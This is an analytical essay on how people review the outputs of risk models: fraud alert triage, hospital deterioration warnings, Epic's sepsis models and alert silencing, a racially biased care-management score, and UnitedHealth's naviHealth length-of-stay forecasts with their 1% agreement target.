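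An agent also has to handle a search that finds nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates cybersecurity alerts and does not treat an empty result as evidence that the activity was harmless. When the agent has used up its searches, it must reach a verdict on the evidence it has, and the verdict goes to a challenge stage. A bank could send such cases to an analyst instead.

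Agents can run into the selective labels problem too. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated company data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among 308 couriers who had received warnings. It used the company's past decisions as labels and built a model with an AUROC of 0.932. But those decisions were reliable in only one direction, so the score mostly measured agreement with the old system. The task instructions had recommended these labels, and the agent did note that they were not proof of intent.

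*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes that a person still review the cases where the agent and the fraud classifier disagree. The chest X-ray tests described earlier are a reason to check this idea carefully, because strong disagreement between reader and model in those tests rarely meant that a review was worthwhile.

Even a fairly good agent may be more useful for sorting alerts than for closing them. The bank with 1,079 alerts a day, 80 of them real, has time to check 400. Suppose an agent dismisses 90% of the false alerts but also 10% of the real ones. That leaves 172 alerts, 72 of them real, so the analysts can check them all and find far more fraud than the 30 or so cases they would find by checking alerts in random order. But if the bank closes the other 907 alerts, it misses eight frauds a day without knowing it.

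If the agent moves those 907 to the back of the queue instead, the analysts still have time for 228 of them. If they choose these at random, they would catch about two of the eight frauds. The bank could estimate the agent's error rate within a few weeks and show the results to its regulator. Raymond Chan of the HKMA said the authority would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a problem with its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

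## Hospital warnings: who sees the alert first

Unlike fraud analysts, whose job is to check alerts, ward nurses have patients to look after. Checking a warning about one patient takes time from the others, and nurses start to ignore warnings if most are false. A hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will get worse therefore has to decide who sees the model's warnings first.

Kaiser Permanente hides its alerts from ward staff and sends them to nurses who work remotely. RWJBarnabas Health sends them to the phones of its rapid-response teams, the critical-care staff who come to a ward when a patient is deteriorating. A system called CONCERN shows a coloured icon to everyone caring for the patient. Deaths were lower with all three, but the quality of the evidence varies, and no study has compared any two of them directly.

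### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

The Advance Alert Monitor is Kaiser Permanente's warning system for its 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, it calculates the risk that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. The model is a logistic regression trained on 649,418 hospital stays that uses test results, vital signs, other illnesses and time already spent in hospital.

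An alert goes out when the risk of deterioration within 12 hours reaches 8%. Of 25 patients exactly at that threshold, only about two would deteriorate in that time. The threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 patients would have about ten. Keeping alerts this infrequent lowers sensitivity to 49%, so the system gives no warning of about half of all deteriorations. Those patients still depend on ward staff to notice that something is wrong, as the British staff did when they called for help for patients below their own score's threshold.

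In a two-hospital pilot that began in 2013, clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. To prevent alert fatigue, Kaiser removed these displays before the wider rollout. Now a remote nurse reads the patient's chart after each alert and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then follows the chart to make sure the hospital completes the agreed steps.

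Reading the chart first takes time, but Kaiser can accept the delay because its alerts forecast 12 hours ahead and don't require an immediate response. The same delay would be dangerous for an alarm that signals a cardiac arrest.

Kaiser can also spread the cost over many hospitals. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, put the load at about 16,000 alerts a year, roughly one every 33 minutes for the whole group but only two a day for each hospital. A single hospital would find it hard to justify keeping a nurse on duty day and night for two alerts a day, and Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may not be able to copy the arrangement.

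There is some evidence that alerts sent straight to ward nurses can fail. Escobar and colleagues cite Bedoya and colleagues' study of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, ward nurses largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed.

### What the staggered rollout can show

Kaiser switched the system on at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals where alerts led to action with hospitals still waiting for it. For the waiting hospitals, they worked out from the records when an alert would have gone out. They also included patients from the year before the rollout began.

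Patients reached the alert threshold in 15,487 hospital stays with the system on and in 28,462 stays without it. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, differences between hospitals and the general trend over time, the relative risk of death with the system on was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues put the adjusted difference at 3.8 percentage points. If the programme caused that whole difference, Kaiser prevented about one death for every 26 stays with an alert.

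The unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals, although some had the system for only a few weeks of the study. Deaths did not increase among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). This is reassuring because staff who hurry to a flagged patient have less time for everyone else.

However, the study can't show how much the remote nurses contributed. Each hospital adopted the whole programme at once, including the risk score, the remote nurses, staff training and standard procedures for emergency and palliative care. Each hospital also had rapid-response nurses on duty at all hours with no regular patients. Any of these could have saved lives. To isolate the remote nurses' effect, Kaiser would have needed some hospitals to keep everything else the same but send alerts straight to the rapid-response nurse.

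In the records of care, Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how patients' resuscitation wishes changed. Patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The researchers therefore could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause. The rollout order was also random only for the first three hospitals, with practical and geographic considerations determining the rest.

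### Straight to the rapid-response team at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 in Epic Systems' patient-record software. The software recalculates it every 15 minutes from vital signs, test results, nursing assessments and age. A score of 60 or more triggers a red alert, and the rapid-response team gets a text message with the main reason for the alert. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group chose this team over the bedside nurse or the attending doctor to reduce administrative work and avoid delays. The group had first tested how often alerts went out at its main hospital, found them too sensitive and adjusted them.

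No remote nurse filters these alerts, so the software has to do more of the filtering. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid-response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported on a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

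A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than Kaiser's rollout, because anything else that changed at the hospitals over the same period could have affected deaths. Differences between the patients explain part of the fall, since the odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for risk but 18% after it. The study also counted only deaths in hospital, which can fall just because more dying patients move to a hospice. Kaiser's 30-day count avoids that problem.

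As at Kaiser, the alerts were part of a larger package. The researchers think staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and messages to rapid-response teams probably worked together. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

At a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds is about a 14% reduction in risk, close to Kaiser's 16%. But the two groups used different scores and had different patients, and the remote nurses may have made a lower threshold workable at Kaiser, so the similar results don't show that the nurses add little.

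*A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested direct alerts with 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, with disappointing results. The software sent alerts to the team for some patients and hid them for the others. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. Escobar and colleagues note that the trial found shorter stays but no change in deaths, but it was far too small to detect a realistic effect on deaths. If 20% of patients die without alerts, a trial needs about 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16%.

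*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), another study of the Epic Deterioration Index, compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the response to it. Nurses and doctors on four general wards received the alerts and followed a shared procedure. The study covered 9,938 patients and found that the share who had a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold.

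This suggests that ward staff can use alerts well when they have an agreed way to respond. But what the result means depends on which of the three outcomes became rarer. Fewer cardiac arrests would be a clear benefit, whereas fewer rapid-response calls might only mean that ward staff handled problems themselves. At RWJBarnabas, the system was meant to work partly by increasing these calls.

### An icon that the whole team can see

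The strongest evidence on warnings without a remote reviewer comes from CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Nurses often notice small changes, such as a paler face or slight confusion, before a patient's vital signs shift. They then check the patient more often and write more notes. CONCERN's model uses patterns in these checks and notes to predict deterioration in the next 24 hours, and updates its score every hour.

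The score appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and double-clicking it shows the details behind the score. The bedside nurse is also a source of the warning, and the icon's main use may be to show doctors that the nurses are worried.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals to show the icon or to continue as usual. Hospital rules for responding to a deteriorating patient stayed the same in both groups. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

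In units with the icon, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. NEJM Clinician gives the number needed to treat as 250, or one fewer death for every 250 patients in units with the icon. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death at any given moment, was 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778). The average stay was 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which Rossetti and colleagues see as a sign that patients got help earlier.

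The increase in transfers could also have lowered the recorded deaths without saving anyone, because the survival analysis stopped at a patient's first event and so did not count deaths that followed an unplanned transfer. This effect is probably small. The differences in rates are equivalent to about 58 extra transfers and about 133 fewer deaths in the icon group, so even if all 58 extra patients had died, they would account for less than half of the gap in deaths.

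Many patients also moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient spent most of that 12-hour shift, but a warning in one unit may have influenced care in the next. This would usually make the icon look less effective than it was.

| | Kaiser Permanente | RWJBarnabas | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the warning first | Remote nurse | Rapid-response team | All nurses and doctors caring for the patient |
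| Comparison | Staggered rollout at 19 hospitals | Before and after at 11 hospitals | 74 randomly assigned units |
| Patients compared | Those who reached the alert threshold | Those at high risk | Nearly all adults who stayed over 24 hours |
| Deaths without and with the system | 20.4% and 15.8%, within 30 days | 23.1% and 18.6%, in hospital | 0.95% and 0.55%, in hospital |
| Adjusted effect on deaths | Relative risk 0.84 | Odds 18% lower | Hazard ratio 0.644 |
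| Intensive care | Admissions 9% lower | No significant increase in transfers | Unplanned transfers 25% higher |

The effect on deaths looks much larger for CONCERN, but the trial covered a very different group of patients. It excluded those with do-not-resuscitate orders or receiving palliative care, and it included many who were never at high risk. The trial does show that a warning can help without a remote reviewer, at least when it is a quiet signal that staff can take in at a glance. The result doesn't apply to text messages or pop-up alerts, which interrupt staff each time.

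### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) gives the model's sensitivity in that test as 33% and its precision as 12%. By these figures, the model flagged nearly one stay in five but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

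Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The researchers considered that definition too imprecise. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and an alert that depends on such an order may come too late to tell the doctor anything new.

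Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems. It beat the original on every measure at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

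To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before they met the definition of sepsis. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and the last three rows of the table count each score above the threshold as a separate alert.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
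| Precision per visit or stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per real case, if sepsis must follow within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts per real case, within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per real case, any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

If each check took three minutes, a nurse who checked every alert would spend almost three and a half hours at Michigan, and 72 minutes at Emory, to find each case that would occur within four hours. Thresholds vary widely between sites, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects.

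The model also misses more cases than the 60% suggests. It gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

However, some of the alerts counted as false may have been correct. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so if staff never recognised or treated a case, a correct alert about it was counted as false. This is another form of the selective labels problem. The definition can also bias results in the alerts' favour, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later count as confirmation. Wong and colleagues think this effect was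 small, since sepsis rates did not change noticeably when version 2 replaced the original.

Alerts with low precision can still be useful, because a few minutes of checking matters little compared with a death from sepsis. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports what happened when one health system made Epic's sepsis scores visible to clinicians. Over the next four months, 1.21% of patients died, compared with 1.82% predicted by a model trained on earlier data. But antibiotic use, long stays and recorded sepsis also fell. A sepsis alert would be more likely to increase antibiotic use, so other changes at the hospitals or a healthier mix of patients may explain part of the improvement.

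### Counting by patient and by prediction

The same model can need between 4 and 8 checks per real case on one count and up to 69 on another. In an invented example, a model scores three patients every 15 minutes. Ann's score is above the threshold for the eight hours before she develops sepsis, which gives 32 high scores. Bob and Carl never develop sepsis, but Bob's score is high for 24 hours and Carl's for 12, which gives 96 high scores for Bob and 48 for Carl.

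The model flagged three patients and was right about one, so its precision per patient was 33%. It produced 176 high scores in total. If a score counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, only Ann's last 16 are correct. Precision per prediction is then 9%, and a nurse would have to check 11 alerts for each correct one. If sepsis may follow at any time in the stay, all 32 of Ann's scores are correct and precision per prediction is 18%.

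Counting by patient treats a day of false alerts about the same patient as a single mistake. It also counts a case as caught if the model gave one high score before sepsis began, even if most of the scores around it were low. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the model caught 60% of cases when counted by patient, but only 25% to 44% of its scores in the last four hours before sepsis were above the threshold.

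*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both counts to 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The study used version 2 without local adjustment, and clinicians could not see the scores. By patient, precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. By prediction, with an eight-hour window, precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction.

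Part of the difference comes from a flaw in the usual way of counting by patient. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This method requires knowing in advance who will develop sepsis and when, and it discards any earlier false alerts for those patients. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alert. This made the model look better at telling the two groups apart.

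Whether to count by patient or by prediction depends on what staff do with an alert. If a first alert puts the patient on a watch list that a team reviews twice a day, counting by patient is closer to the actual work. Counting by prediction is more realistic when every alert makes somebody stop and open a chart. A hospital that buys a model for its precision by patient and then sends a message for every high score will overwhelm its staff.

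At Michigan and MetroHealth, about 4% of the scores that weren't followed by sepsis within four hours were above the threshold. With 96 scores per patient per day, that is nearly four false alerts per patient per day, or about 134 a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser's nurses get one new alert a day for the same number of patients. The two systems predict different things, but most of the difference in alerts comes from Kaiser counting only new alerts and accepting a lower sensitivity.

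### What silencing hides

Hospitals are unlikely to send a message about the same patient every 15 minutes. Most use silencing, which blocks further alerts for a set time after the first. An eight-hour silence limits alerts to three per patient per day. Wong and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the number of alerts but precision stayed low. Silencing removes correct alerts along with false ones, so it saves work without making the remaining alerts more accurate.

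Pausing alerts after the first one can also suppress the alert that matters most. Suppose a patient arrives at 8 a.m. and the score sets off an alert at 9. A nurse checks, finds nothing wrong, and the software stays silent until 5 p.m. If the patient develops an infection in the afternoon and the score jumps at 2 p.m., nobody receives an alert.

Tuttle and colleagues found signs of this. When they simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think that patients who go on to develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which then blocks the later, correct ones. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, an eight-hour silence that starts on arrival covers much of the period when most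 cases begin.

The simulation probably exaggerates the harm, because it treats a patient whose later alerts are silenced as if staff had forgotten the first one. A nurse who checked that patient at 9 may well look in again at noon. The software can't guarantee that second check, which depends on what the hospital asks staff to do after a first alert.

RWJBarnabas's rule is safer in one respect, because its six-hour silence can start with a rapid-response call, which means that critical-care staff have been asked to see the patient. But a sepsis alert can also start the silence, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked at the patient. A hospital could start the silence only when somebody records that they have checked the patient, and end it early if the score rises sharply. RWJBarnabas is now studying patients whose scores are rising fast, aiming to reach them before they cross the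 red threshold.

Kaiser's remote nurses can do something similar using their own judgement. They keep following a patient's chart after the first alert, so someone can still be watching the patient during a quiet period for the ward.

### Alerts confirmed within three hours

If checking alerts promptly saves lives, patients should do better when staff respond quickly. The best-known evidence for this comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss its sepsis alerts. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of sepsis models, reports that TREWS had a precision of about 27% in a test with about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. It also reports about 109 alerts per true case for Epic's original model, but that figure appears to count individual alerts, so it can't be compared with the one for TREWS.

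Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of about 19%, after adjustment for symptoms and severity. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

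The comparison isn't a fair test of speed, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly. Sepsis in a feverish patient with an infected wound is easy to confirm and relatively easy to treat. A patient with heart failure, kidney disease and low blood pressure might have sepsis or might be getting worse for another reason, so the doctor may hesitate over the alert. That patient is more likely to die even if the doctor confirms the alert immediately.

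An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 500 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while 500 have an unclear illness and 20% of them die. Assume that quick confirmation doesn't affect anyone's risk of death. Clinicians confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours and 40% of the unclear ones.

| | Obvious cases | Unclear cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
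| Confirmed within 3 hours | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed within 3 hours | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

The difference is 4.2 percentage points, larger than the one in the study, although confirmation did nothing.

Differences in how sick the patients were could bias the result in either direction. If doctors hurry to the patients who look worst, the promptly confirmed group includes more people likely to die, and the study underestimates the benefit of speed. If the sickest patients are the hardest to diagnose, the study overestimates the benefit. Statistical adjustment can correct only for what is in the records, and a doctor at the bedside sees more than that. Staffing could also affect the result, since an overworked ward may be slow both to confirm alerts and to give antibiotics, fluids and other care.

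A hospital could get a clearer answer without withholding any alerts. The software could send reminders for a random half of the alerts that nobody has opened after an hour. On average, patients in the two halves would be equally sick and their cases equally obvious, so neither factor could explain faster confirmation and fewer deaths in the half with reminders.

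## Care-plan risk scores: enrolment in extra care and length of stay

Staff have to act on a sepsis alert within hours, but other scores affect a patient's care for weeks or months. Health systems use them to choose who gets a dedicated nurse, and insurers use them to estimate how long a patient will need a nursing home. As with sepsis alerts, a doctor usually reviews these scores before they affect the patient's care. At one American hospital, doctors were free to depart from the score but corrected little of its error. Former employees of one insurer say that a performance target made it risky to disagree with the forecast.

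### Two thresholds for extra care

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used scores, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

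The hospital had doctors review patients whose risk scores fell between two thresholds. The software automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patients' records and insurance claims and considered whether they would benefit from the extra care. It did not refer patients below the 55th percentile.

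A doctor with 1,000 typical patients would therefore see 30 picked out for the programme and have another 420 to consider. The programme had room for far fewer, and only 1.3% of patients enrolled. Even if all of them had come from the top 3%, more than half of that group would not have enrolled, so factors other than the score influenced enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues mention the doctor's practice site, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous.

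### How a cost forecast misses sick patients

The score was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Cost is easy to measure from insurance claims and is usually higher for sicker people. But care for Black patients in the study cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to transport, less time off work, less trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. Race was not an input to the score, but leaving it out did not help because the costs being predicted already reflected this difference.

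Suppose each chronic illness adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's bills and $2,400 to a Black patient's, because the Black patient gets less treatment for it. If the cut-off for extra care is a predicted cost of $12,000, a White patient qualifies with four illnesses and a Black patient needs five. The real gap was about as large. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

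A hospital that checked the score against later bills would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups but poorly calibrated for illness. The problem came from using cost as the outcome instead of illness. Selective labels were not the cause, because the hospital had an outcome for every patient.

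To estimate how many patients this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. They swapped a pair whenever the Black patient was sicker, and continued until patients near the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients in the group selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

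A hospital shouldn't expect a better score to achieve all of that. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which nobody can know exactly in advance. A more realistic test is to train new scores on the same data with different outcomes to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three, and compared the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

| What the score predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
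|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also had more of the illnesses that the programme is meant to manage, but it accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme mainly to save money.

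### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors knew their patients and could see more than the score, so one might expect them to have enrolled the sicker ones. To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with four simulated groups of the same size. In two of the simulations, they kept the actual number of places at each score percentile and changed only who got them.

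| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with the same score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted illnesses among patients with the same score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted illnesses overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

If doctors had enrolled patients by score alone, about 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2%. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most illnesses would have raised it to 29.2%. Doctors closed 0.9 points of this 10.9-point gap, or about 8%, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

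One reason is that reviewers cannot correct cases they never see. The swaps raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off above the 50th percentile, including the 55th, where referrals began. Some Black patients who were not referred were sicker than White patients who were, and a doctor reading only the referrals would not have seen them. A hospital can reduce this problem by letting doctors nominate patients with any score and by reviewing a random sample of patients below the cut-off. Reviewers would have to judge that sample by illness, because judging it by cost would repeat the original mistake.

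But the table shows that the referral threshold was not the main obstacle. Picking the sickest patients at each score, while keeping the number of places at each score the same, would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%, about four-fifths of the possible improvement. By this measure of illness, the patients who enrolled were no sicker than patients picked at random from those with the same scores.

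This was not entirely the doctors' fault. Some patients probably declined, others were ineligible, and a doctor may have had good reasons to choose someone with fewer illnesses who would benefit more. Each doctor also saw only their own patients and couldn't compare them with everyone else in the health system. Still, the doctors' review did little to correct a score that predicted the wrong thing.

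Changing what the score predicted reduced the racial disparity much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to predict a combination of illness and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### A forecast of when a patient can leave

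An older patient who breaks a hip may spend several weeks in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, normally covers up to 100 days of this care after a hospital stay of three days. Many people instead choose Medicare Advantage, where a private insurer provides the cover and the government pays most of the cost. These insurers must cover what Medicare covers, but they can review whether a patient still needs the care, and they save money when patients leave sooner.

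UnitedHealth, the largest of them, uses naviHealth, a company it has owned since 2020, for these reviews. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, forecasts how long each patient will stay by comparing details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical ability with those of about six million earlier patients. Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their articles for the health news site STAT, describe an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder whose forecast stay was 16.6 days. Her insurer, another naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or reach the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

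In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group gives its account of how the reviews work. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient and uses the forecast to plan ahead, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. The forecast also helps the coordinator set dates for checking whether the patient still needs to stay. At each check, the coordinator can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician, who is the only person who can end coverage. The company says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

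This approval gate is sensible on paper, because a coordinator can approve days alone but a refusal also requires a doctor. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1, so the system works only if coordinators settle most cases themselves. It protects patients as long as coordinators feel free to approve the days they think a patient needs.

### A target of 1%

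Ross and Herman report that coordinators were not free to do this. According to internal documents, naviHealth set a target for 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast days, and tightened it to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to the total across a coordinator's patients, so if ten patients had forecasts totalling 100 days, their stays had to total less than 101 days. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, was dismissed for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

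According to The Hospitalist, the lawsuit against UnitedHealth similarly alleges that employees had to follow the forecasts strictly or face discipline. UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that it neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. The spokesperson added that supervisors looked into the reasons when a coordinator missed the target, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

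These two accounts can both be true. Even if only doctors refuse coverage, coordinators decide which cases reach them, so a target that discourages coordinators from approving more days can increase refusals without any change in the rules for doctors.

The 1% target leaves little room for extra days. One coordinator told Ross and Herman about a list of 27 patients, one of whom had a forecast of 17 days. If all 27 had that forecast, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow 4.6 extra days for the whole list. Ross and Herman also cite a case, reported by an association of nursing homes, of a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Approving those 16 days would use more than three times the margin for the whole list. Under the 3% target, the margin would be 13.8 days, which is still too little.

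Even a coordinator who makes no mistakes can miss the target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but each patient's real need typically differs from the forecast by about eight days (the standard deviation). A coordinator who approves exactly what each of 27 patients needs will then exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time. Over a year, about 580 patients would pass through such a list, and the coordinator would still miss the target in about three years out of ten. If the forecasts were one day too short on average, the coordinator would miss it in more than 99 years out of 100.

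The real target was somewhat easier to meet than this, because the 2023 figure included short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. It was also an overall total, so a coordinator could give one patient more days if others left early. This supports the company's point that the target did not fix the length of any one stay. But a coordinator who wants another week for a stroke patient has to offset it with shorter stays for other patients, which isn't possible if the forecasts are already too short for most of them.

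A target for agreement with the model removes the main reason for having a reviewer. A review prevents a loss only when the reviewer disagrees with the model and is right. If the reviewer has to agree, the review takes time and has no benefit. Coordinators at naviHealth could be penalised if patients stayed too long, but the reported target set no limit on how far stays could fall short of the forecast.

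Such a target also makes the forecast look better than it is. If coordinators keep stays close to the forecast, the forecast will match the records even if many patients went home too early. If those stays enter the database, the software will base later forecasts partly on stays that earlier forecasts shortened. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the database covers the care of other Medicare Advantage members, but gave few details about where the data came from.

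The choice of outcome causes problems here, as it did in the care-management programme. Obermeyer told Ross and Herman, "Length of stay is not some biological variable." Some people leave nursing homes because they have recovered and others because their money or insurance has run out, and the software learns from both kinds of stay.

naviHealth could judge its coordinators without comparing them with the forecast. A doctor who can't see the forecast could review a random sample of each coordinator's cases and say how many more days each patient needed. The company could also count how many patients returned to hospital soon after leaving, and how many won an appeal.

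### What the denial figures do and do not measure

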